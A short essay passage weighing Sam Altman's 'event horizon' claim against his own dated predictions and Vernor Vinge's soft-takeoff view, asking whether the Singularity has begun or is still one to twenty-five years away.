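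If "event horizon" means a limit on prediction, Altman contradicts himself, because in the same essay he predicts systems with novel insights in 2026, useful robots possibly in 2027, and abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s. He may only have meant that there is no way back, as with anything that crosses the boundary of a black hole. The training pauses show that developers can still stop, at least briefly. Whether they could stop for good depends on governments and rivals as well as on the technology.

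Vinge expected arguments of this kind in a soft takeoff, so the claim that one has begun can't settle whether the Singularity will come before 2040. People who count any useful feedback loop would say the Singularity is already here, while for those who require a mind better than the best human experts at virtually everything, it could still be one or twenty-five years away.
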